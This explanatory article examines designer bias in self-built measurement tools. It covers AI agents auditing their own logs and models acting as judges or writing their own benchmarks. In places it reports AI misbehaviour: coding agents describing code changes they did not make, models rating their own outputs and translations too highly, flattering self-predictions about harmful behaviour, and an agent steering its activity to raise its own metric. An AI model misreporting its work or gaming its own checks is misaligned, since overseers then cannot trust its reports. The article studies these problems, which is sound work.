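# Bias in self-measurement tools built by the system they measure

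## What a self-measurement tool is and how a measurement can be biased

A self-built instrument is a test, log, metric or program designed by the system it measures or by that system's maker. Designer bias is systematic error in a measurement caused by the choices of whoever built the instrument.

For example, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and edit files as well as answer questions, might keep a text describing its own character that includes a rule to make decisions without asking permission. The agent might then write a program that searches its activity records for requests for permission, counts them, and reports how far its conduct departs from the rule. In *Is a Self-Model a Mirror or a Blueprint?*, Nao, an agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, describes a real program of this kind that it wrote for itself.

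The agent can count correctly and still produce a wrong report, because it also decided which records to search, which phrases qualify as a request, and what the count means. A model that writes the tests for its own code and a company that publishes test results for its own product are in much the same position.

### How an agent persists, and why it might measure itself

A language model works on a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026) describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Nothing in the window outlasts the session by itself. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh window, according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*.

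OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, part of the manual for a program that runs personal agents, lists a typical set of files: SOUL.md for persona and tone, AGENTS.md for operating instructions, a dated log for each day, and an optional MEMORY.md for long-term notes. The program loads the persona and instructions at every session. A file like SOUL.md can serve as a self-model file, a text in which an agent records what it is like and how it should act, and which its software reloads each time. The daily logs are raw, but OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tells the agent to go through them every few days and keep what seems worth keeping in its long-term notes. A program that reads MEMORY.md therefore reads a history that the agent has already edited.

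Loading a description into a model does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Zhang and colleagues gave agents nine tasks, each depending on one written rule, and ran each task four times. When the rules were in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed them in every run of eight tasks. When the same rules were in AGENTS.md, which Claude Code does not read, it never followed them on three of those eight. The ninth task depended on a rule about which instruction takes priority, and no agent followed it under any arrangement. Personas have a similar weakness. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving a model an agreeable or self-controlled persona clearly changed its answers about itself but barely changed its measured flattery of users or its risk-taking.

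An easy way to check an agent's behaviour would be to ask the agent. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 language models behaved on nine evaluations, covering tendencies such as caving to pushback and lying under pressure, and had each model predict its own rates. The predictions correlated with the behaviour at 0.04, where 1 is perfect tracking and 0 is none. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Asking about "you" did reliably make the predictions more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate they gave for a generic agent.

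Models made better predictions from records than from introspection, but they had no special advantage in reading their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its measured history, its predictions reached 0.19, while a separate model with the same history reached 0.28. This is a reason for an agent to keep logs and let someone else read them.

xiaoxiaotu, in *Building a Mirror That Doesn't Lie*, gives the unreliability of self-description as the motive for building a measurement system. This agent logged each of its autonomous sessions under one of six activity types. After the first week a single type, exploration, made up 43% of the entries, and much of that was philosophical self-reflection. The agent had been describing its interests as wide.

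Behaviour can also shift during a long session, which a description written beforehand would not reveal. *ContextEcho* (2026) detects such shifts by copying a session at up to 12 points, asking the model the same question after the real history and after filler text of equal length, and comparing the answers. Some of this checking is already a commercial feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and reorganises its memory accordingly.

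### Construct, instrument and score

A construct is the property one wants to measure, such as autonomy or honesty. The instrument is whatever produces a score for that property, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects it. The idea comes from psychology, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Nobody can observe a personality trait directly, so a questionnaire needs evidence that it measures the trait and not, say, the respondent's wish to look good.

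*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks an AI test into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. For the mathematics test GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The builder makes choices at every step. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 such tests and found that 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined their phenomenon, nearly half used a disputed definition.

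xiaoxiaotu ran into the same trouble without a research literature to lean on. The question was whether it was a good agent. It split that into curiosity, proactiveness and the like, and computed ratios for each from labels that it had assigned to its own activities. The ratios looked scientific, but they were self-description again, this time with decimals. By its own account, the agent had confused what it could measure with what it wanted to measure, and it later dropped the labels.

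One can write any single score as a sum:

observed score = true value + designer bias + random noise

or X = T + B + E. The noise E is the part that changes unpredictably when one repeats the measurement. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error in just this way and notes that it equals the total error minus the systematic error. The bias B is systematic, so it comes back every time. (Systematic error can have other sources, such as a fault in the logging software, which the sum leaves out.)

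An invented example shows the difference between bias and random error. Suppose an agent takes 70% of its decisions without asking permission, giving it a true autonomy score of 70. Its measuring program searches for the words "Should I" and misses the third of requests that the agent phrases another way. The program therefore counts requests in 20% of decisions instead of 30%, and on average it reports a score of 80, a bias of +10. Each run samples 25 decisions at random, so chance moves the score by about 8 points either way. Four runs might give 84, 72, 88 and 80, with a mean of 81.

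| Runs averaged | Typical noise in the average | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +10 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4 | +10 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 2 | +10 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | +10 | 10.03 |

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but the bias stays the same. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise, so it can never fall below the bias of 10. Repetition makes matters worse in one respect. A single result of 80 has a 95% range of roughly 64 to 96, which includes the true value, but after 100 runs the range is about 78 to 82, and the true value lies well outside it.

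An ordinary error bar therefore describes only E, and many test builders do not report one. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. NIST, the American standards agency, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on implicit assumptions and misstate the uncertainty.

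A constant bias is fairly harmless for some purposes. If the program adds 10 points every time, the agent can still use it to see whether its autonomy rose or fell between March and April. A bias that depends on what is being measured is a bigger problem. If the agent switches from "Should I" to "Shall I", its score jumps even though its conduct hasn't changed.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a real case of low noise with low validity. Contreras put 300 questionnaire items about typical model behaviour to 25 models, 30 times each. The answers were very steady, and the five scales built from them had internal consistencies of at least 0.93 out of 1. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. Self-report correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average across the five scales, with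 wordiness a partial exception at 0.40. Contreras estimated that the human ratings were noisy, but not noisy enough to explain such a low average. A constant bias couldn't explain it either, because adding 10 points to every model's score doesn't change a correlation. The error must therefore have differed from model to model. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

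### Who builds, who is under test, and who gains

Every measurement of this sort involves a builder who designs the instrument, a system being measured, and a party that gains from a good score. How much these overlap varies from case to case.

| Situation | Builder of the instrument | System measured | Party that gains from a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent measures itself | The agent, often in an earlier session | The same agent | Its operator or developer, if they rely on the result |
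| A model writes its own test | The model | The model's own work, such as code | Its developer, and the model where training rewards a pass |
| A developer evaluates its own model | The developer | The developer's model | The developer |
| An outsider evaluates the model | The outsider | The developer's model | The developer; ideally not the outsider |

A model "gains" from a passed test only in the sense that training may reward the pass. That reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to the pass, whether the model wrote good code or an easy test.

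Bias in a self-measurement tool has three causes, which are often confused. An honest assumption is a good-faith belief about the thing measured that the builder writes into the tool, such as the belief that every request for permission contains the words "Should I". A shared error is a mistake that both the measured system and its checker make, so their agreement hides it. A stake in the outcome is an interest in a good score, which can influence what the builder tests, how it scores the tests and which results it publishes.

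All of these causes contribute to the same term B, and the score alone doesn't show which are present. An agent with nothing to gain can still build a badly skewed tool. When an agent does have a stake, it may affect which results are reported, even if each result is correct. Kearns cites work showing that model companies' selective reporting distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The stake need not be financial. xiaoxiaotu reports that once its log tracked a certain ratio, it began to steer its activities towards improving it. An evaluator with no stake can also introduce a shared error by using the wrong checker, which is a real risk now that the checker is so often another language model.

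### Judge models and model families

A judge model is a language model that scores its own output or another model's. Judges are popular because many questions about a model's output, such as whether an answer is helpful or a page is well designed, have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues found judge models in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

Anyone who opens the code of the program that searches for "Should I" can see its assumption, but a judge model's assumptions are harder to see. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that when an instrument learns how to turn observations into measurements, its training data and implicit assumptions become part of the measurement, often without the user seeing them. Users can inspect the written instructions to a judge, but those instructions only partly determine the score.

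A judge's origin matters because models in the same family, which come from one developer and share training data and methods, may well have the same blind spots. In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to score GPT-5.2 Pro's answers about itself. They acknowledge that a judge from the same family "may couple biases", and they plan to add judges from other families and human raters who do not know which system they are rating.

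A milder remedy is to have a separate agent do the judging. An engineer at Anthropic tried this on design and programming work and found that it helped, but the separate judge was also a language model and still tended to rate language models' output generously. The engineer then adjusted the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from the engineer's own. This made the judge more useful but also built the engineer's taste into the measurement.

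Contreras went further and used three judges from three families, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which rated models from its own developer. Averaging over judges cancels only the errors on which they differ, and checking whether the judges agree does not reveal the errors they share. On the responsiveness scale, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human raters'. The difference rests on a single statistical test across 25 models, and Contreras calls it suggestive, not established. Still, a team that had checked this scale only against judge models would have concluded that it worked.

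## How the builder's assumptions enter the tool

Nao calls its program mirror.py, and the program gave bad advice even though its count may have been exactly right. Nao works alongside a human partner and keeps its self-model in a file named will.md, one line of which tells it not to ask for permission. In March 2026 the agent reported that mirror.py had compared this line with its logs, found 13 requests for confirmation in 2,489 recorded actions (0.5%), and advised it to rewrite the file to match its behaviour. The same advice came up in 175 consecutive sessions. Nao ignored it each time, and eventually looked into why. (Another post that Nao published that day puts its total at 172 sessions, so the figure of 175 is probably loose.)

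The builder of a tool like this decides what to measure, which data to use, how to label them, what to compare them with, when to raise an alarm and what to recommend. Nao, an AI agent, blames the comparison, but its posts suggest problems at nearly every other step too. Those posts are self-published and describe the agent's own behavior, and the same is true of the posts by xiaoxiaotu, another agent, that serve as a contrast below. Two such accounts can show how a tool goes wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

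### What to measure, and in which data

mirror.py treated autonomy as the absence of requests for confirmation. Nao itself has a subtler view of autonomy. In a companion post it says that it gradually settled on confirming actions with an outside impact and carrying out the rest. Under that policy, checking before it emails a stranger is good judgement, but mirror.py would count the check as a lapse. A count of requests also can't register the opposite mistake, an action that Nao should have cleared with someone and didn't.

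Even the builder's choice of question format can affect the results. Contreras wrote two sets of questions about the same behavioural tendencies. One set used plain statements for models to agree or disagree with, and the other used short scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The choice of data matters as much. Most of Nao's 2,489 actions were presumably steps such as opening a file, which nobody would think to ask about first. If only 100 of them raised a real question of permission, Nao asked in 13% of those cases, and the 0.5% figure mostly reflects how many small steps the log contains. The log's format also changed. By Nao's figures, lines added after session 95 were on average more than three times as long as earlier ones, because Nao had begun to record its reasons and its confidence.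 If a program reads both parts of the log the same way, its builder has assumed that they are the same kind of record.

Nao found a plainer example of this in its daily briefing, a summary that another of its programs prepares for each session. The briefing listed nine job applications from a file that Nao updated by hand, while a database that updated automatically held 61. The briefing had run for weeks without raising an error, because nothing in it depended on the two sources agreeing.

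### How to label the data

Someone also has to decide what counts as a request. Searching for set phrases is the obvious method, but it can fail badly. Contreras counted certain phrases in models' responses to check their behaviour without human raters. A list of disclaimers worked reasonably well, since people rated models that used more of them as wordier (a correlation of 0.41). But people rated models that used more refusal phrases as less guarded (−0.42), the opposite of what the list was meant to detect, and Contreras set that measure aside. Both lists presumably looked sensible, and Contreras needed the human ratings to find out which one worked.

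mirror.py may have had a similar problem. Nao recalls asking for permission too much during its first few dozen sessions. Thirteen requests, even if every one of them came in the first 60 sessions, would be about one request in every five sessions, which hardly sounds excessive. Perhaps those few were especially annoying, or perhaps the program missed most of them.

A language model can do the labelling instead, but this adds new choices, such as which model to use and how to word its instructions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models and several wordings of the instructions. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. About 31%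 of the conclusions were wrong with the strongest models, and about half were wrong with small models. Most of the errors were failures to detect real differences.

All of this can result from ordinary choices of model and wording, without bad intent. Someone with a stake in the result could also exploit that freedom. By choosing among models and wordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false effect in 94.4% of the cases where none existed. Careful phrasing helps little, since wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis accounted for, while the nature of the task explained 21%. A small number of human labels helped more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

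### What to compare, when to raise an alarm and what to recommend

Nao identifies the comparison as the mistake, and divides the lines of a self-model file into three kinds. A description, such as "I prefer directness", reports how the agent already behaves. An instruction, such as the line about permission, sets a goal. An affirmation confirms a trait that experience has already shown. A description needs correcting when behaviour departs from it, whereas departing from an instruction means only that the agent has not reached the goal yet. mirror.py treated every line as a description because the earlier version of Nao that wrote the program had thought of the file that way.

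That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the program had another fault. It rated the gap at "severity 10.0". Nao doesn't explain the scale, but the agent made 13 requests in 2,489 actions, so it acted without asking 99.5% of the time. "Doesn't ask for permission" describes such an agent very accurately, so the alarm was wrong even if the line was a description. The program would behave like this if it added up the contrary examples and ignored the actions that fitted, and its score could then never fall as the log grew.

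Alarm thresholds can greatly change a result. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with written descriptions, to measure how often coding agents misdescribe their own work. Their main detector combined three signals with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, raised an alarm below a score of 0.61, and flagged 1.7% of the requests. An alternative detector, which used a language model to compare the meaning of texts, flagged 60%. Gong and colleagues had labelled 600 requests by hand, and these labels showed that only about 8% of the alternative's alarms were correct. Nao had no comparable labels to set its threshold against.

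The last step was mirror.py's advice, which was always to change the file, although changing the agent's behaviour would also have closed the gap between the two. This is riskier for an agent than for a person correcting a diary, because the agent's software reloads the file in every later session. If Nao had written that it sometimes asks for permission, its later sessions might have taken this as guidance and asked more often, and the tool would then have helped to produce the behaviour it was reporting.

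### Nao's repair

Nao considered tagging each line of will.md as a description, an instruction or an affirmation, but decided against it because the tags would spoil the file's prose and reflect its own biases at the time of tagging. It also considered doing nothing, since it was already ignoring the program's advice, but a future session without that background might follow the advice and delete a goal. Nao instead changed mirror.py to add a note that the claim may be a goal when a gap is severe and its trend line is flat.

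Nao did not trust itself to tag which lines are goals, but the repair depends on its judgement just as the tags would have, because Nao decided that a flat trend is the mark of a goal. A reader could at least have disputed the tags one by one. Nao also had a simpler cue available, since "don't ask for permission" is in the imperative, and an imperative is normally an instruction. Nao was right to write in the note only that the claim "may" be a goal, so a later session still has to think about it.

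A flat trend is a poor sign of a goal. Suppose a file contains the line "I write concisely" but the agent always writes at length. The gap will be large and steady, so the program will add the new note and present concise writing as a possible goal, when the description is false. An instruction that works will produce a shrinking gap, so it gets no note, and the program keeps recommending that the agent rewrite it.

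The case that prompted the repair may not meet the repair's condition. Nao calls the trend flat across 175 sessions, but also says that the evidence is concentrated before session 60. If the 13 requests had been spread evenly across the sessions, only four or five would have come before session 60. Nao doesn't give the actual split, but one can test a few possible splits.

| Requests before session 60 | Requests after | Rate before, per 100 sessions | Rate after, per 100 sessions |
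|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Even the mildest of these splits more than halves the rate. One possible explanation is that the program plots accumulated evidence, not current behaviour. A running total would climb until about session 60 and then hardly move, so it would look flat on a small chart. If the program does plot a running total, the new note will eventually appear beside any severe fault the agent has overcome and make the outdated line look like a goal. If Nao corrects the chart to show the current rate, the line about permission will slope downwards in the early sessions, and the note may disappear from the line it was written for.

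A falling rate is also evidence about whether the instruction has any effect, a question Nao calls unverifiable. The instruction may still be keeping the rate low, 0.5% may be Nao's natural rate, or the instruction may have changed Nao's behaviour early on and now serve only as a safeguard. A drop around session 60 would best fit an early change, but it wouldn't prove that the instruction caused it, because Nao's criteria for asking became clearer over the same period and its human partner was giving it feedback.

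Nao says that a 100-session experiment without the line is not feasible. Time can't be the only obstacle, because Nao has run as many as 34 sessions in a day. The bigger problem is that requests are rare. At the average rate, 100 sessions would contain about seven requests, and even if removing the line doubled that number, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A gap does not show which side is wrong

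mirror.py resolved every disagreement in favour of the log. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, explains why no fixed rule of this kind is reliable. An agent is epistemically akratic when it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. Nao was in a similar position, since it kept a line that its own tool kept rejecting, although an instruction is not strictly a belief.

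Agolli describes two agents that each hold a conclusion they reject in their self-assessment. The first has correctly worked out that a software library has a security flaw. A reliable reviewer has warned, without finding any error, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. The second agent infers from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger are not unique, so the conclusion has no support, as the agent correctly recognizes in its self-assessment. The conflict looks the same in both cases, although only the first agent should keep its conclusion.

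Siding with a self-assessment whenever it has a good record can be a mistake, as Agolli shows with an invented example. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, a reviewer warns against all of them, and 900 of the warnings are right. The agent has an internal signal that helps it decide which conclusions to keep. Its self-assessment has no access to that signal but has some evidence of its own.

| Agent's decision | Self-assessment | Soundly reasoned | Badly reasoned |
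|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

A self-assessment that is accurate overall can still be unreliable in the cases where it disagrees with the agent. This one is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases (38 + 2 + 44 + 836). But giving it a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If the agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses one for keeping a bad one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37.

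Agolli stipulates these numbers and acknowledges that no study has yet shown a real model with this structure. Another example in the paper makes the general point without depending on which side is usually better informed. Two groups of 1,000 cases have the same pattern of agreement and conflict, but 95 of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps are sound in the first group and only 45 in the second. A veto does harm in the first group and good in the second, so the pattern of conflict alone cannot show whether a veto will help.

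A conflict is still useful as a reason to check. In the example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are bad, compared with one of the 39 that the agent keeps with its self-assessment's approval. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt scrutiny, but should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves results. On that view, mirror.py's alarm was useful as a prompt to look at the line, which Nao could have done after the first session instead of the 175th. Nao would have found that the log and the file could both be right and the mistake could lie in comparing them, a possibility outside Agolli's examples, where one side must be mistaken.

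### xiaoxiaotu's log and its tags

The agent xiaoxiaotu gave up a belief about itself when the data contradicted it. However, the 43% share for exploration comes from only 14 sessions, according to an earlier post by the same agent, *How I Used Three Files to Break Behavioral Monotony* (17 February 2026), so it amounts to six sessions. If those 14 were a random sample of the agent's habits, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%. The complete absence of two of the six types, data analysis and helping its human partner, is firmer evidence.

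The agent chose the labels itself, and they hid some of the problem. Its philosophical notes, social media posts and blog articles fell under different types, but by its own account they were mostly the same reflection in different formats. It then adopted a rule against more than three sessions of one type in a row, and measured the result with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of items spreads over categories:

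H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of sessions with label i. With six labels, the maximum is log₂ 6, or about 2.585. In *How I Used Three Files to Break Behavioral Monotony*, H rises from 1.877 (72.6% of the maximum) to 2.571 (99.5%) over the first 20 sessions under the rule. The formula takes only the labels as input, so twenty philosophical essays spread evenly across the six labels would have scored just as well. The agent did report new kinds of work, including an analysis of trading data for its partner, so the change wasn't only in the labels. It also concedes that the rule does nothing about sameness within a type.

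The agent's next system was more elaborate and worse, and its human partner later called it "pretty bad". After reading several theories of personality, xiaoxiaotu began to tag each session by function, style of engagement, novelty and who benefited. These were the self-assigned labels it later dropped. The simple type label had at least described what the agent did, whereas the new tags described what the activity meant, which only the agent could say. The agent noticed that it was spending more attention on choosing tags than on whether the activity was worth doing.

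According to xiaoxiaotu's postscript, the log went back to a timestamp, a description and a "trigger", which records why the agent began each activity, with options such as curiosity or its turn in the rotation. That list omits the activity type, which produced the 43%. This is an odd choice of what to keep, because the trigger reports the agent's own motive, one of the hardest things in the log for anyone else to check.

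### Whether a tool can reveal its builder's blind spots

Nao warns that a tool for detecting an agent's blind spots may share them, because it runs on the same "cognitive architecture" as the agent. *The Mirror Problem*, from the blog samiopenlife, makes a stronger claim. It describes a critic that the blog's author built to watch the author's own conduct, and concludes that a critic with the same training cannot identify conceptual blind spots that the training never covered.

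This is too strong as a general rule about self-built tools, and both agents' experiences count partly against it. xiaoxiaotu expected its log to show wide interests, but the log did not show them. A builder's expectation about the result is not part of the program, so the data can contradict it. Nao's case is harder because the mistaken assumption was in the program itself. Even so, Nao kept finding reasons not to follow mirror.py's advice, and this conflict led Nao to discover the assumption.

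An assumption in a tool can come to light when its results clash with something else the builder knows or does, but many assumptions never produce such a clash. A program that searches only for "Should I" returns a believable number every time, so nobody has a reason to look further. Much can stay hidden even after a builder finds one assumption. Nao's post reports such a discovery but doesn't address the severity score or the contradiction about the flat trend.

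Other people also contributed to both discoveries. xiaoxiaotu says it was completely unaware of its one-sidedness until it saw the log, but according to *How I Used Three Files to Break Behavioral Monotony*, its human partner also noticed the pattern, and the agent was already reflecting on its repeated reflection by its third session. Nao reports that its partner pointed out three blind spots in its designs in a single day. Nao then made a routine of checking for such problems. It writes down what a design is for, waits some number of sessions, and compares that purpose with how the design works in use. This routine revealed the briefing's mismatch between nine and 61 applications. An agent can evidently find some of its own design errors this way, at least once someone has shown it that such errors exist.

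Nao likens its situation to the observer problem in physics. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a different limit on observers who measure themselves. An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, in classical or quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), in the classical case this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system.

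If a system consists of five on-off switches and the observer is three of them, the system has 2⁵ = 32 states and the observer has only 2³ = 8. Each observer state must stand for four system states on average, so the observer cannot tell those four apart. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out that a second observer might be able to check whether the first observed perfectly, but would face the same problem about itself.

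Breuer's theorem gives no reason to think that mirror.py had to be wrong. It limits how complete a system's measurement of itself can be, which has little to do with bias. A thermometer measures very little about a room but can still give the right temperature. Similarly, an agent could count its requests for permission exactly while knowing very little else about itself, and an outsider, to whom the limit doesn't apply, could still count the wrong phrases. The theorem also concerns present states, while a log describes past ones.

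### Records the agent did not label

xiaoxiaotu concluded that it should have started from data it hadn't labelled itself, such as version history (the record of every change to a set of files), file changes, server logs of its requests to other programs, and activity on outside platforms. It could falsely say that it wrote a script out of curiosity, but the script's existence and length don't depend on what it says.

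The suggestion is good, but xiaoxiaotu goes too far in calling these things it cannot fabricate. An agent that can edit files usually also describes each change, and those descriptions can be wrong. In the sample that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand, the most common kind of mismatch, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent had not made. Overall, clear mismatches occurred in 0.4% of pull requests for the coding agent Devin and up to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These rates are rough, because the detector missed 45% of the clear mismatches in the test sample, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged there were false positives. The changed code itself and server logs that the agent cannot edit are safer evidence.

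Such records replace the agent's labels, but someone still has to interpret them. A version history can show that xiaoxiaotu added 300 lines to a file, but someone has to read those lines to learn whether they are more philosophy. A version history would be even less useful for checking mirror.py, because a request for permission is a sentence in a conversation and usually changes no file. The best record of those requests is the full transcript that the agent's software saves. Nao could have someone who hasn't seen the program's count mark the requests in a sample of transcripts, then check how many of them mirror.py had found.

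## Tests that a model writes for itself

mirror.py searched records that already existed. A language model can also write the test material itself, and then its habits and mistakes can get into the questions as well as the scoring.

Usually, a person gives the model a topic, a style and a length. The model writes a question to match, sometimes with an answer key, and repeats this until it has a benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions with a method of scoring. Several models, often including the one that wrote the questions, then answer them. If there is a key, a program can check the answers against it. Otherwise a judge model marks each answer, and the judge may also be the model that wrote the questions.

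Developers have models write their own tests mainly because human-written tests are slow and expensive to produce. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that models now reach top scores within months of a benchmark's release, and that people can hardly build benchmarks for some languages. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *SILENCER* that people may eventually be unable to write questions hard enough for the best models. Both groups found that models tend to score too high on benchmarks they wrote themselves.

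### Three models, each first on its own benchmark

Xu and colleagues studied translation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Their main results concern translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara, languages in which models have had relatively little text to learn from. For each language, each model wrote 200 texts on assigned topics in assigned styles. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written it marked the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues turned the marks into ranks, with 1 the best, and averaged the ranks over the four languages.

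| Translator | Rank on Gemini's benchmark | Rank on GPT's benchmark | Rank on Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. (Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 would add up to 6, but these columns add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so ties must have been common.) The bias of a model is its rank on its own benchmark minus its mean rank on the benchmarks of its peers:

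bias = own rank − mean rank from peers

For Claude, the difference is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. A negative number means the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. The same calculation gives −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT. Claude's results are the hardest to interpret for anyone choosing a translator, because Claude came first on its own benchmark and last on the other two.

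The size of the bias varied a good deal between languages.

| Language of the texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Luo | −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Aymara | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Kurdish | +0.005 | −0.15 | −0.43 |

Gemini in Kurdish is the one exception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models know Kurdish better than the other three languages and so write more varied texts in it. That may be right, but GPT and Claude still favoured themselves in Kurdish.

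These figures compare a model's ranking of itself with its peers' rankings, not with human judgement, and the peers have biases of their own. Suppose three models are equally good, and each puts itself first and ties the other two for second place. Each then ranks 1 on its own benchmark and 2 on the others, which gives it a bias of −1, although a fair judge would have tied all three for first. Part of Claude's −0.550 may similarly come from Gemini and GPT favouring themselves over Claude. Xu and colleagues accept that they measure relative self-preference, not distance from the truth. Even so, the three benchmarks cannot all be right about which model is the best translator.

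### Writing the texts and scoring the translations

A model that both writes the test texts and scores the translations might favour itself by writing texts it can translate well or by scoring its own translations too highly. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric. They also had the models score translations of human-written texts.

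| Who does what | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes, metric scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| People write, model scores | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Every model showed some bias when it only wrote the texts. This bias made up about four-fifths of GPT's total, half of Gemini's and a sixth of Claude's. The bias grew significantly in all three when the model also did the scoring, which is the familiar self-preference of judge models.

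Xu and colleagues say that the two sources of bias compound each other, but the figures are not simply additive. Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only scored human-written texts than when they did both jobs. The human-written texts were a different set, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and the fractions above are rough.

Google makes both MetricX-QE and Gemini, and four of the study's five authors work there. But if the metric always favoured Gemini, it would improve Gemini's rank on all three sets of texts, and the subtraction in the bias formula would largely remove the effect.

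### Why a model's own texts might suit it

One possible cause is that a model avoids writing texts it cannot translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote an English translation alongside each text, which gave it a reason to keep the text easy to translate. Xu and colleagues compared these texts with ones the models had written without a translation. Translations of the first group scored better in every case they report. The error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 for Gemini's Bemba texts, but only from 4.07 to 3.89 for Claude's.

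That shows the paired texts were easier, but easier texts create a bias only if they give an extra advantage to the model that wrote them. When the models wrote Bemba texts without translations, the biases were −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT and −0.76 for Claude. Only Gemini's was smaller than before, so avoiding hard texts can't be the main cause.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on each model's repetitive style. They scored pairs of texts from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters they shared, comparing each text with the five most similar texts from each model. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against other GPT texts, including those on unrelated topics, but only 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. The other two models' texts were also most similar to texts from the same model. All three models used a narrower range of words than human writers did, despite instructions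 that varied the topic and style.

In extreme cases a model got stuck in a loop, which happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini translated it as a normal passage ending with "various other activities". Xu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a model handles its own broken writing better than its competitors do.

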